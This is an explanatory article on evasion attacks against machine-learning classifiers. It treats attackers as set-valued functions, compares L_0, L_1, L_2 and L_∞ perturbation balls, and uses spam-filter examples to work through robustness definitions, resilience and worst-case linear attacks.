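# Attackers as set-valued functions, and L_p balls as a model of evasion attacks

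## What is an evasion attack, and what must a model of the attacker state?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter, for example, classifies email as spam or legitimate. Its developers train it on emails that people have already labeled, using a learning algorithm that adjusts the filter's internal numbers so that its answers match those labels as often as possible. At test time, after training, the filter classifies new emails that nobody has labeled. An evasion attack is a change someone makes to an input at test time to get a wrong answer from the trained classifier.

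The filter works on a list of d numbers, the features of the email. In the simplest design, each feature stands for one word and is 1 if the word occurs and 0 if it does not. This list is the instance x, and the true label is the class the email really belongs to. With a vocabulary of five words (*free*, *pills*, *syntax*, *meeting*, *thanks*), an advertisement for free pills becomes x = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0).

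Many filters give each word a weight, add up the weights of the words in an email, and classify the email as spam if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose the five weights are 2, 3, −2.5, −1.5 and −0.4, and the threshold is 1.5. The advertisement scores 5, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds *syntax* and *meeting* to the text, the instance becomes z = (1, 1, 1, 1, 0), the score drops to 1, and the filter lets the email through. The email still advertises pills, so its true label is still spam and the filter has made an error. The altered instance z is a manipulation of x, and the difference z − x = (0, 0, 1, 1, 0) is the perturbation.

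Evasion also includes altering malware until a detector classifies it as harmless, and altering images so that they fool a neural network but look unchanged to people. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) uses these two examples. The image literature calls such manipulations adversarial examples. Poisoning is a separate kind of attack, in which the attacker tampers with the training data. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field's first decade, distinguishes the two attacks by which data the attacker can change. An evader can change only test data.

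### Goal, knowledge and capability

Whether a filter is secure depends on the attacker. Security researchers therefore describe the attacker with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

The attacker's goal may be any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. These goals are the same when there are only two classes, but differ when there are more. Biggio and Roli describe an experiment on the vision system of a humanoid robot, which sorts objects into 28 classes. Making it mistake a laundry detergent for a cup is at least as hard as making it give any wrong answer for the detergent. The goal can also include a margin. A careful attacker pushes the classifier's score well past the threshold, because the defender could undo an attack that barely crosses it by moving the threshold slightly.

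The attacker's knowledge can range from everything about the classifier (the features, the training data, the learning algorithm and the final weights) to almost nothing beyond its outputs on test inputs. Researchers call the first case white-box and the second black-box. In between, an attacker can collect similar data, train a substitute classifier, find inputs that fool it, and try them on the real one.

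Assuming too weak an attacker can make a detector look much safer than it is, which is a good reason to test against an attacker who knows everything. Biggio and Roli describe a detector for malicious PDF files that Šrndić and Laskov built in 2013. The most aggressive evasion strategy its builders could think of worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files when the detector used a nonlinear classifier, and they credited the nonlinearity. According to Biggio and Roli, the attack was too crude for a nonlinear classifier. Šrndić and Laskov themselves later showed that an attack could defeat detectors of this kind by following the gradient of the classifier's score, the direction in which the score changes fastest.

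Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, surveyed attacks on image classifiers and criticised both attack and defence papers for leaving the attacker's knowledge vague, which makes their results hard to compare. They found that information about the attacked model matters most, but that an attacker without it can do nearly as well with information about the training data or the training process.

Capability covers which features the attacker can alter, in which direction and by how much. A malware writer has to keep the program working. Removing an embedded object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, while inserting one is easy, so a feature that counts objects can go up but not down. The attacker also has practical reasons to limit the size of the changes. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) notes that a larger malicious PDF takes longer to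 transmit and so infects fewer machines, and that a heavily rewritten spam message conveys less of what the spammer intended.

The idea of evasion makes sense only if the attacker's capability is limited. A spammer with no limit could replace the advertisement with a note about a meeting, which the filter would correctly let through.

L_p distances are one way to specify an attacker's capability, but they don't specify its goal or knowledge. Researchers often combine them with the assumption that the attacker knows everything, since that is the worst case.

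### Measuring the size of a perturbation

Write δ = z − x for the perturbation, with one entry δ_i for each feature. Its size depends on a number p, and four choices account for nearly all of the literature. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) lists them as possible measures of what the attacker pays:

- p = 0: the number of entries δ_i that differ from 0
- p = 1: |δ_1| + |δ_2| + … + |δ_d|
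- p = 2: √(δ_1² + δ_2² + … + δ_d²)
- p = ∞: the largest of |δ_1|, |δ_2|, …, |δ_d|

The same change can have a different size under each norm. For example, a spam filter's features might count how often each of three words occurs. If the spammer adds three occurrences of the first word, deletes four of the second and leaves the third alone, then δ = (3, −4, 0). The L_0 size is 2, because two features changed. The L_1 size is 3 + 4 = 7, the number of occurrences added or deleted. The L_2 size is √(9 + 16) = 5, the straight-line distance between the two instances. The L_∞ size is 4, the largest single change. A budget of 4 therefore allows this change under L_0 or L_∞, but not under L_1 or L_2.

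When features only take the values 0 and 1, a perturbation has the same size under L_0 and L_1, because every changed feature changes by exactly 1. The perturbation (0, 0, 1, 1, 0) from the first example has size 2 under both. Its L_∞ size is 1, and it would still be 1 if the spammer had changed all five words.

For every p from 1 upwards the size is a norm in the mathematician's sense, with the general formula

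‖δ‖_p = (|δ_1|^p + |δ_2|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p).

As p grows, the largest entry in absolute value dominates the sum. For (3, −4, 0), the formula gives about 4.02 at p = 10 and approaches 4 as p goes to infinity, which is why the size of the largest single change is called L_∞.

The "L_0 norm", which counts changed features, is not actually a norm. A norm must satisfy three conditions: only the zero vector has size 0, the size of a sum never exceeds the sum of the sizes, and multiplying a vector by a number multiplies its size by that number's absolute value. Counting changed features satisfies the first two conditions but not the third. For example, (3, −4, 0) has size 2, so doubling it to (6, −8, 0) should give size 4, but the size is still 2.

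The name comes from another limit, which omits the outer power 1/p and lets p shrink towards 0. Each nonzero entry contributes an amount that approaches 1, and each zero entry contributes nothing. For (3, −4, 0) the sum is 7 at p = 1, about 3.73 at p = 0.5 and about 2.03 at p = 0.01, and it tends to 2, the number of nonzero entries.

The count is still a distance between two instances, called the Hamming distance, so "within k of x" has a clear meaning for p = 0 too. Because of the failed condition, rescaling pixel values from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1 divides every L_1, L_2 and L_∞ size by 255 but leaves every L_0 size unchanged.

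### How capability became a distance

Work on evasion began with spam, and with prices instead of limits. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described a game between a classifier and an adversary who turns each malicious instance x into another instance A(x). Changing a feature has a cost, the costs add up, and getting an email past the filter earns the adversary a fixed reward. The adversary looks for the cheapest set of changes that works and makes them only if they cost less than the reward. (Their A(x) is a single instance, the adversary's best move. In later work A(x) is the set of all instances that the adversary could produce.)

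In the simplest experiment, the spammer could only add words, at a cost of 1 each for a reward of 20, which limited the attack to 20 added words. The filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence in an email word by word, much as in the example above, so the spammer's best plan was to add the most innocent-looking words first. On a collection of mail from a linguistics mailing list, the filter missed 94 of 481 spam emails before the attack and all 481 after it.

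Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that anticipated the attack, and this one missed only 93. That result is less reassuring than it looks, because they gave the filter the adversary's costs and assumed that the adversary would play exactly the predicted strategy.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the filter. Their spammer sends test emails to an account behind the filter and sees which ones arrive. The cost of a message x is Σ a_i |x_i − x_i^a|, where x^a is the email the spammer ideally wants to send and a_i is the weight on changes to feature i. This is a weighted L_1 distance, so deleting the product's name can add more to the cost than deleting another word. When all the weights are 1 and the features record only whether a word occurs, the cost is the number of changed words.

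The experiment used two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages and a spammer who could change any of about 23,000 common English words. The median successful message needed 23 changed words against a naive Bayes filter and 10 against a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up weights. Finding that message took a median of 261,000 test emails for naive Bayes and 119,000 for maximum entropy. These figures exclude runs in which the spammer never found a starting point, which were 16% for naive Bayes and 28% for maximum entropy.

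The lowest cost of a successful attack determines whether an attacker with a given limit can succeed. In the five-word example, changing one word never gets the advertisement through, but changing two can. The lowest cost is therefore 2, so a spammer needs a budget of at least 2. Both the lowest cost and the limit are still used to define attacks. *Evaluating the Evaluators* divides evasion attacks into those that do the most damage within a fixed budget and those that search for the smallest perturbation that works.

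Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, took the defender's perspective. They wanted classifiers that do not rely too heavily on any one feature, partly because sensors fail, so they studied how to train classifiers that stay reliable when features disappear. In the terms used here, an adversary who may delete up to k features has an L_0 budget of k and can change a feature only to 0.

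*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first released in 2013) centres its model of the attacker on an explicit maximum distance. The attacker starts from a malicious instance x⁰ and looks for the instance x that minimizes the classifier's score g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max. The distance d depends on the application and should reflect the attacker's effort. The tester increases d_max to see how quickly the classifier's performance falls.

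For malicious PDFs, the features were keyword counts, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. Biggio and colleagues used the L_1 distance, so d_max was the number of added keywords, which they varied from 0 to 50. When the attacker had full knowledge of a linear classifier, it failed almost every time after 5 to 10 additions. For images of handwritten digits, they also used L_1 and allowed a total change of 5,000 grey levels across 784 pixels, enough to turn about 20 pixels from black to white or to shift every pixel by about 6 levels out of 255.

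*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy and colleagues, made the subject famous but had a different purpose. It posed the problem of finding, for an image x and a wrong label l, the perturbation r with the smallest L_2 size such that the network assigns x + r to l and every pixel stays in its permitted range. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues were trying to find out what networks had learned and expected large changes to the background or the objects. The changes were almost invisible. According to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), people could not tell the altered images from the originals on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and several different networks often misclassified the same altered image.

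The mathematics resembles Lowd and Meek's, but the distance is now only a rough guide to whether a person would notice the change. A spammer loses sales by changing a word, whereas an attacker loses nothing by making a pixel slightly brighter. Biggio and Roli object to a belief that grew out of the image work, that an adversarial example should be as small a change as possible. The smallest change shows how sensitive a classifier is, but a real attacker who may go as far as d_max has no reason to stop short of it, and will use the whole allowance to make the wrong answer as confident as possible.

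The image version still became the default. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, observed that attacks largely used the L_0, L_2 and L_∞ norms, even while researchers disputed whether such norms are meaningful outside images, or even for images. Learning theorists now usually start from the set of permitted manipulations and treat distance as one way to specify it. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, allow any set for each instance x. They describe the standard choice for images as the set in which no pixel changes by more than a small fixed amount, which is an L_∞ ball around x.

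## How does a function from inputs to sets describe an attacker?

What an attacker can do often depends on more than distance. A spammer may be able to add words to an advertisement but not delete the name of the product, and usually has no control over other people's email. A more general description lists, for every instance x, all the instances the attacker could turn it into. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, write the attacker as a function

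A: X → 2^X.

X is the set of all possible instances and 2^X is the set of all subsets of X. The function takes one instance x and returns a set, A(x).

A filter with three word features gives a small example. The words are *pills*, *meeting* and *thanks*, and 100 is short for the instance (1, 0, 0), an email that contains *pills* and neither of the other words. For a spammer who can add one word but can't delete any,

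A(100) = {100, 110, 101}.

The original email belongs to the set because the spammer can always send it unchanged.

### Stability and robustness

Write g for the classifier and f(x) for the true label of x. Calzavara and colleagues define two properties:

- g is stable at x if g(z) = g(x) for every z in A(x).
- g is robust at x if it is stable at x and g(x) = f(x).

Robust accuracy is the share of test instances at which g is robust. Stability alone does not make a filter useful, since a filter that never blocks anything is stable at every email against every attacker.

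Suppose the filter gives *pills* a weight of 3 and the other two words a weight of −1 each, and blocks any email that scores above 1.5. The advertisement 100 scores 3, and its two altered versions score 2 each. The filter blocks all three, and the email is spam, so the filter is robust at 100. It is not robust at 110, because the spammer can add *thanks* to get 111, which scores 1 and gets through.

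The L_p attacker is a special case:

A_{p,k}(x) = {z ∈ X : ‖z − x‖_p ≤ k}.

The ball contains only valid instances. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the L_∞ budget is 0.1, a pixel at 0.95 can go up by only 0.05.

The spammer in the example is not an L_p attacker. The L_0 ball of radius 1 around 100 is {100, 110, 101, 000}, and the spammer can't produce 000. No other choice of p or k fixes this. Deleting *pills* has size 1 under every L_p distance, and so does adding *meeting*, so a ball contains both changes or neither. Balls are also symmetric, meaning that if z is within k of x, then x is within k of z, but the spammer can change 100 to 110 and can't change it back.

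The filter lets 000 through, so it is not robust at 100 against the L_0 ball, although it is robust there against the actual spammer.

The definition comes from program verification. Calzavara and colleagues follow a 2020 paper in which Ranzato and Zanella verified ensembles of decision trees. They had already used the same idea in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (2019), under the name "adversarial region". This is a function P that gives each x a set P(x), and in its most general form the only condition is that x belongs to P(x). Ranzato and Zanella call a stable classifier "robust", so their robustness results need a separate check that the prediction is correct.

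Verification researchers already reasoned about sets of inputs. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes tools that replace the exact values a variable can take with a simpler set containing all of them, such as an interval. Whatever the tool proves for the larger set is true of the program. Ranzato and Zanella apply this to a classifier's score. In one example, the attacker's set is the L_∞ ball of radius 1 around the point (5, 1), a square with infinitely many points. A simple calculation put the score between −9.2 and 12.7, which doesn't settle whether its sign can change. A sharper calculation narrowed the range to between 0.2 and 3.1, which proves that the classifier is stable on this square.

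Learning theorists write A as U and call it a perturbation map. In *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, Montasser (2023) studies learning with and without knowledge of the attacker's sets.

### The worst manipulation decides

Because the definition covers every z in A(x), one successful manipulation is enough to make the classifier fail at x. Suppose an email contains none of 1,000 particular words, and a spammer can add up to three of them. A(x) then has 166,667,501 members. If the filter blocks all but one, it is not robust at x, even though a spammer guessing at random would need about 167 million tries on average to find it.

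If every A(x) contains x, robust accuracy is the average over test instances x of

min over z ∈ A(x) of 1[g(z) = f(x)],

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The formula takes the worst case over manipulations but only an average over instances.

A(x) contains everything the attacker could produce, however hard it is to find. A filter that Lowd and Meek's spammer could beat only after many thousands of test emails therefore fails just as it would against a spammer who knew all the weights. This means a proof of robustness remains valid when someone invents a better search method. Šrndić and Laskov's PDF detector, which looked safe only against crude attacks, had no such proof. The drawback is that A(x) doesn't measure how hard a classifier makes it to find a successful attack.

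An attack program can miss a manipulation that works, so its failure to find one does not prove robustness. Robust accuracy measured with such a program is therefore an upper bound on the true value.

The attacker also has to find one manipulation that defeats the whole classifier. Calzavara and colleagues illustrate this with three decision trees that vote. A decision tree compares features with thresholds. In the example, an instance has the value 11 on a feature that the attacker can change by up to 2 in either direction. One tree errs if the value drops to 10 or below, another errs if it rises above 12, and the third has its threshold at 17, which the attacker can't reach. The attacker can cause either of the first two errors, but no single value causes both, so the majority vote stays correct.

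### Comparing attackers

If A(x) is contained in B(x) for every x, an attacker described by B can make every manipulation that an attacker described by A can. Enlarging the sets therefore cannot raise robust accuracy. If A(x) = {x} for every x, the attacker cannot change the input, and robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy.

To see how much the choice of sets matters, suppose an email is spam exactly when it contains *pills*, and the test set has one email of each of the eight possible kinds. The weighted filter above misclassifies only 111, which it lets through.

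| Attacker | Where the filter is robust | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | everywhere except 111 | 7/8 |
| Adds up to one word, to spam only | 000, 010, 001, 011, 100 | 5/8 |
| Adds up to one word, to any email | 011, 100 | 2/8 |
| L_0 ball, k = 1 | 011 | 1/8 |
| L_0 ball, k = 2 | nowhere | 0/8 |

The most realistic attacker adds words only to spam. For this attacker, A(x) = {x} for every legitimate email, because the spammer doesn't write those. An L_p ball with the same budget for every email can't represent this attacker.

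Inclusion is useful when the real attacker's sets are awkward to work with. A tester can choose a simpler attacker whose sets contain the real ones and try to prove robustness against it. A successful proof also covers the real attacker, but a failed one leaves open whether the model is robust to the real attacker. Here the L_0 ball with k = 1 contains every input the spammer can produce, but the filter's robust accuracy is 1/8 against the ball and 5/8 against the spammer.

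Two attackers can also be combined by taking the union of their sets. A classifier is robust at x against A(x) ∪ B(x) exactly when it is robust there against both A and B. The L_0 ball of radius 1 is the union of the set reachable by adding up to one word and the set reachable by deleting up to one word. If both attackers can change any email, the filter is robust against adding at 011 and 100, and against deleting at all four legitimate kinds of email. Its robust accuracy is therefore 2/8 against adding and 4/8 against deleting, but only 1/8 against the union, because 011 is the only email in both groups. The accuracy against the union can't be computed from the two separate accuracies alone, since it depends on which emails the groups share.

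A union also doesn't cover an attacker who makes one change after the other. Replacing *pills* with *meeting* turns 100 into 010, which requires both a deletion and an addition.

### From costs to sets

A cost function like those in the early spam work gives a set once it is combined with a budget B:

A(x) = {z ∈ X : cost(x, z) ≤ B}.

If the cost is an L_p distance, A(x) is an L_p ball. Costs can also differ for adding and deleting words. If adding a word costs 1, deleting one costs 100 and the budget is 1, A(x) describes the spammer who can add one word. Any attacker function that always allows x can be written this way by assigning a cost of 1 to members of A(x) and 2 to everything else, with a budget of 1.

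Replacing costs with sets discards the differences in cost between manipulations. Every manipulation inside the set counts as equally available, and everything outside it as impossible. This can change which of two filters looks better. Suppose the minimum cost of a successful attack on filter F is 1 for half of the spam emails and 9 for the other half, while on filter G it is 5 for every spam email. The average is 5 for both. With a budget of 4, F is robust on half of the spam and G on all of it. With a budget of 5, F is still robust on half, but G is robust on none.

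Reporting robust accuracy at every budget also shows how large a budget attackers need, since the share of emails still safe at budget B is the share for which a successful attack needs a budget larger than B. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) uses separate terms for the two kinds of measure. It defines adversarial risk as the probability that an attacker with a given budget can cause an error, and robustness as the average distance from an instance to the nearest error.

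Diochnos and colleagues proved limits on both the error rate under attack and the average distance to an error for instances with n binary features, when every combination of values is equally likely. With 10,000 features and any classifier that is wrong on 1% of instances, an attacker who can change about 117 features can raise the error rate to 50%, and changing about 234 can raise it to 99%. The average distance to an error is at most about 117 features. They caution that their results don't cover distributions that produce images or voices.

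Even the full curve leaves out what the attacker gains, which Dalvi and colleagues modeled as a reward, so A(x) can show that an attack is possible but not whether it is worthwhile for the attacker.

### Which label should a manipulation have?

The definition of robustness compares the prediction for z with f(x), the true label of the original instance, even though the true label of z, f(z), may be different. If someone deletes *pills* from the advertisement 100, the result is a harmless email, and a filter that lets it through is correct.

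Diochnos and colleagues sorted the definitions in the literature by what each compares g(z) with. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) studies two of these definitions under different names.

| An attack succeeds if g(z) differs from | Name in Diochnos and colleagues | Name in Gourdeau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| g(x), the original prediction | prediction change | – |
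| f(x), the original's true label ("constant-label") | corrupted instance | constant in the ball |
| f(z), the manipulation's true label ("true-label") | error region | exact in the ball |

All three agree if the classifier labels x correctly and no manipulation changes the true label. Otherwise they can differ greatly. The next table gives robust accuracy on the eight kinds of email against the L_0 ball of radius 1.

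| Filter | Constant-label | True-label |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks exactly the emails with *pills* | 0/8 | 8/8 |
| The weighted filter | 1/8 | 4/8 |
| Blocks nothing | 4/8 | 0/8 |

The filter that blocks exactly the emails with *pills* never makes a mistake, but under the constant-label definition it is not robust anywhere, because the attacker can always change its prediction by adding or deleting *pills*. The filter that blocks nothing scores 4/8, the highest constant-label score possible. No filter can be robust at both 000 and 100, because they have opposite labels and each is in the other's ball. The eight kinds of email form four such pairs, so no filter can score above 4/8.

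The same thing happens whenever two instances with different labels share a manipulation, since the classifier can give that manipulation only one label. For distance-based attackers with budget k, Pydi and Jog (2022) point out in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that a constant-label error rate of zero is possible only if the two classes are at least 2k apart.

The constant-label definition can also be too lenient. The weighted filter gives the same prediction to every email within one change of 011, so it counts as robust at 011. But one of those emails, 111, is spam, and the filter lets it through. Gourdeau and colleagues note that neither definition is stricter than the other in general.

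Parity is an extreme example. The label depends on whether the number of ones among certain features is odd or even, so changing any one of those features changes the true label. Even the function that defines the labels therefore fails at every instance under the constant-label definition with a budget of 1, although it never fails under the true-label definition.

The constant-label definition is popular partly because it is easy to use. A tester needs only the label of x, which comes with the test set, whereas the true-label definition requires someone to label every manipulation. The constant-label definition also makes sense when instances have no fixed true label.

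The true-label definition also makes learning difficult. Gourdeau and colleagues prove this with an example that can be adapted to spam. Suppose that every email contains either both *free* and *pills* or neither, and that only one of the two words makes an email spam. A filter can't learn which word it is from any amount of training data. An attacker who adds or removes one of the words creates an email that is spam under one rule and legitimate under the other, so any filter misclassifies it under one of the rules. If both rules are equally likely, the filter's expected error rate under attack is at least 1/2.

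Diochnos et al. and Gourdeau et al. nevertheless prefer the true-label definition, because it is the only one under which every successful attack is a real mistake by the classifier. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) describes this definition as much less studied than the constant-label one.

Choosing A well removes most of the conflict between the two definitions. Against the spammer who adds up to one word to spam only, both definitions score the three filters 8/8, 5/8 and 4/8. This spammer never changes the true label, so comparing g(z) with f(x) gives the same result as comparing it with f(z). Whether an L_p ball also preserves the true label depends on the budget k.

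### Resilience: checking the neighbours of test instances

Testers measure robust accuracy at the instances in their test set, and a proof of robustness at x doesn't cover an attack that starts from a slightly different instance. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beyond Robustness* that this can create a false sense of security. Their example uses a small decision tree and an attacker with an L_1 budget of 0.75. Moving the test instances slightly lowers robust accuracy from 0.7 to 0.4, because more of them end up close to the boundary where the prediction changes.

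Their alternative, resilience, uses a second set, N(x), of neighbours that could have been in the test set instead of x. A classifier is resilient at x if it is robust at x and stable at every member of N(x). The definition requires only stability at the neighbours because nobody knows their true labels. In the decision tree example, N(x) contains every instance within L_∞ distance 0.5 of x, and resilience is 0.4 for both test sets. Resilience can never exceed robust accuracy, which can never exceed ordinary accuracy.

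With continuous features, resilience often amounts to robustness against a stronger attacker. Suppose N(x) and A(x) are balls under the same norm, with radii r and k. Every point within r + k of x is then within k of some neighbour in N(x), so if the classifier is stable at all those neighbours, its prediction can't change anywhere in the larger ball. Resilience at x is therefore the same as robustness at x to perturbations of size up to r + k. Here, resilience adds a separate allowance, r, for the choice of test instances, and the tester still has to decide how large r should be.

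A large random test set weakens the objection. With 1,000 instances, the standard error of robust accuracy is at most about 1.6 percentage points, so two random test sets of that size would almost never give robust accuracies of 0.7 and 0.4. The objection is stronger when the test set is small, or when someone treats a proof at x as a guarantee for inputs near x.

Calzavara and colleagues check resilience by first finding a region where the classifier is certainly stable, without using test data, and then checking whether N(x) lies inside it. The same region can be used for global robustness, which applies to all possible inputs. A globally robust classifier may answer "no reliable prediction", but it must give any two sufficiently close inputs the same class unless at least one of them gets that answer. An existing classifier can be made globally robust if it gives a class only inside the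 stable region and answers "no reliable prediction" everywhere else.

### Attacking a whole distribution

For a whole population of inputs, robust accuracy becomes a probability. A legitimate email is vulnerable to an L_p attacker if it lies within k of the region that the filter classifies as spam, so the error rate on legitimate email under attack depends on the probability of that region after expanding it by k in every direction. Pydi and Jog show that the expansion of a Borel set, the standard kind of set in probability theory, is not always a Borel set, so this probability can be undefined. Using the larger family of Lebesgue-measurable sets solves the problem when instances are lists of d real numbers and the distance is a norm. Pydi and Jog also prove that the highest error rate the attacker can cause is the same whether the attacker changes individual inputs by at most k or replaces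 the distribution of each class with any other within an ∞-Wasserstein distance of k. Informally, as *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) explains, these are the distributions one can produce by moving each point by at most k. This result connects evasion to optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) uses the connection to study surrogate risks, which are substitutes for the error rate that training algorithms can minimize more easily.

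## What may the attacker change under each choice of p?

With two features, an L_p ball of radius k is a region of the plane around the instance x. For p = ∞ it is a square with sides of length 2k, centred on x. For p = 2 it is a disc of radius k. For p = 1 it is a diamond whose corners lie directly above, below, left and right of x, at distance k. For p = 0 and k = 1 it is a cross made of the horizontal and vertical lines through x, each spanning the valid values of the feature that varies along it. For p = 0 and k = 2 it contains every valid pair of feature values.

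With d features, the L_1 ball has 2d corners. At each corner, one feature changes by the full budget k and the rest stay the same. The L_∞ ball has 2^d corners, where every feature moves up or down by k. The L_2 ball is round, so it has no corners.

### p = 0: a few features, each changed by any amount

An L_0 attacker can change up to k features, where k is a whole number, and give each one any valid value. Turning a pixel from black to white uses as much of this budget as brightening it by one grey level. The model fits a loan applicant who can falsify up to three answers on a form before the lender gets suspicious, however large each lie is.

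The L_0 ball is also awkward to search because, unlike the other three balls, it isn't convex. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its members. With k = 1, the L_0 ball around (0, 0) contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), which changes both features. The ball consists of flat pieces that meet at x, one for each choice of k features. For an image with 784 pixels and k = 7, there are about 3.5 × 10^16 choices.

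The effect of a limit on how many features may change also depends on whether a feature is a pixel or a single colour value. A colour image stores three values for each pixel, for red, green and blue. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,024 pixels and therefore 3,072 colour values. An attacker who may change any six values can spread them over six pixels, while one who may change two pixels can change six values only within those two pixels.

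*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) measures an attack by the number of pixels it changes. Its attack, CornerSearch, needed to change at most 7 of the 784 pixels (0.89%) for half of the test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and at most 2 of the 1,024 pixels (0.2%) for half of those in CIFAR-10. Each CIFAR-10 pixel has three colour values, so changing 2 pixels can change up to 6 values. A better search might succeed by changing fewer pixels.

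### p = 1, 2 and ∞: a total, a length and a limit per feature

An L_1 ball limits the total change, which the attacker can make to one feature or divide among many. It fits an attacker for whom each unit of change has a drawback, such as the malware writer in the experiments by Biggio and colleagues, whose PDF grew longer with every keyword added.

An L_2 budget limits the sum of the squared changes, so a large change to one feature uses more of it than the same total change spread over several features. Changing one feature by 3 uses as much of the budget as changing nine features by 1 each. This fits an attacker with limited energy, such as someone who plays an interfering sound at a speech recogniser, because the energy of a digital sound is proportional to the sum of its squared sample values.

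An L_∞ budget limits each feature separately, so the attacker can change all of them by up to k at once. This fits an attacker who has access to every sensor in a factory but will set off an alarm if any reading is off by more than a fixed tolerance.

*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives the usual budgets for CIFAR-10 as 12 for L_1, 0.5 for L_2 and 8/255 for L_∞, with colour values between 0 and 1. The table converts them to the 0–255 brightness scale of an ordinary image file.

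| Budget | Most concentrated change | Change spread evenly over all 3,072 values |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1, k = 12 | 12 values go from one end of the range to the other | about 1 level each |
| p = 2, k = 0.5 | one value moves by about 127 levels | about 2.3 levels each |
| p = ∞, k = 8/255 | no value moves by more than 8 levels | 8 levels each |

### The worst case for a linear score

For a linear score, such as the weighted sum in the spam filter, the attacker's best move has an exact formula. The score is w·x = w_1x_1 + … + w_dx_d, and a perturbation δ changes it by w·δ. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the score and every feature has enough room to move. (To lower the score, the attacker makes the opposite changes.)

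- For p = ∞, each δ_i can be anything from −k to k, so feature i can add at most k|w_i|. The attacker can collect this amount from every feature at once, by raising features with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights. The score rises by k(|w_1| + … + |w_d|), which is k‖w‖_1.
- For p = 1, a unit of change to feature i adds at most |w_i|. The attacker therefore does best to spend the whole budget on the feature with the largest weight in absolute value. The score rises by k‖w‖_∞.
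- For p = 2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that w·δ is at most ‖w‖_2‖δ‖_2, with equality when δ points in the same direction as w. The attacker changes each feature in proportion to its weight, and the score rises by k‖w‖_2.

In all three cases, the largest possible rise is k‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and 1/∞ counts as 0. Here ‖·‖_q is the dual norm of ‖·‖_p. Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the general proof uses Hölder's inequality.

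Take w = (4, 2, 1, 1) and k = 1:

| Attacker | Best perturbation | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|
| p = ∞ | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 8 |
| p = 2 | about (0.85, 0.43, 0.21, 0.21) | √(16 + 4 + 1 + 1) ≈ 4.69 |
| p = 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 4 |

The L_∞ attacker does best here partly because a budget of 1 is a looser limit for p = ∞ than for p = 1.

Dual norms also give the smallest budget that changes the classifier's answer. If the score is a distance m from the threshold, the attacker needs a budget of m/‖w‖_q to reach it. With m = 3 and the same weights, that is 3/8 = 0.375 for p = ∞, about 0.64 for p = 2 and 0.75 for p = 1. For a linear classifier, these formulas show whether an instance is stable without searching for an attack.

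The p = ∞ formula adds up the weights, so many small weights can matter more than one large one. Zhao gives an example in which a classifier relies on many features that each carry only a little information. Suppose 10,000 independent features each average 0.05 for one class and −0.05 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. One feature alone is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that uses its sign is wrong less than once in a million instances.

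An L_∞ attacker with a budget of 0.1 can shift every feature by 0.1 towards the wrong class. This reverses the average and makes the classifier wrong almost every time, although each change is only a tenth of the feature's normal variation. An L_1 attacker with the same budget can shift the average by only 0.00001.

L_0 needs a separate calculation because the weights alone don't determine the worst case. If features had no limits, changing a single one with a nonzero weight could raise the score by any amount. When values run from 0 to 1, changing feature i can raise the score by at most w_i(1 − x_i) if its weight is positive, and by at most |w_i|x_i if its weight is negative. The attacker calculates this maximum increase for every feature and changes the k features where it is largest.

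For example, let w = (4, 2, 1, 1) again and x = (0.9, 0.2, 0.5, 0). The four features can add 0.4, 1.6, 0.5 and 1. With k = 1, the attacker changes the second feature and gains 1.6. The first feature has twice the weight but is already close to its maximum. With k = 2, the attacker also changes the fourth feature and gains 2.6 in total.

### From a linear score to an attack on a neural network

A neural network has no fixed list of weights like this, but a small enough change to the input usually has a nearly linear effect. Attack programs use the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The gradient g of the loss at x lists how fast the loss rises as each feature increases. For a small perturbation,

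loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g·δ.

This is a linear score with g in place of w, so the best small step follows from the same formulas. For p = ∞, the attacker moves every feature by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. One such step with the full budget is the fast gradient sign method, which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced.

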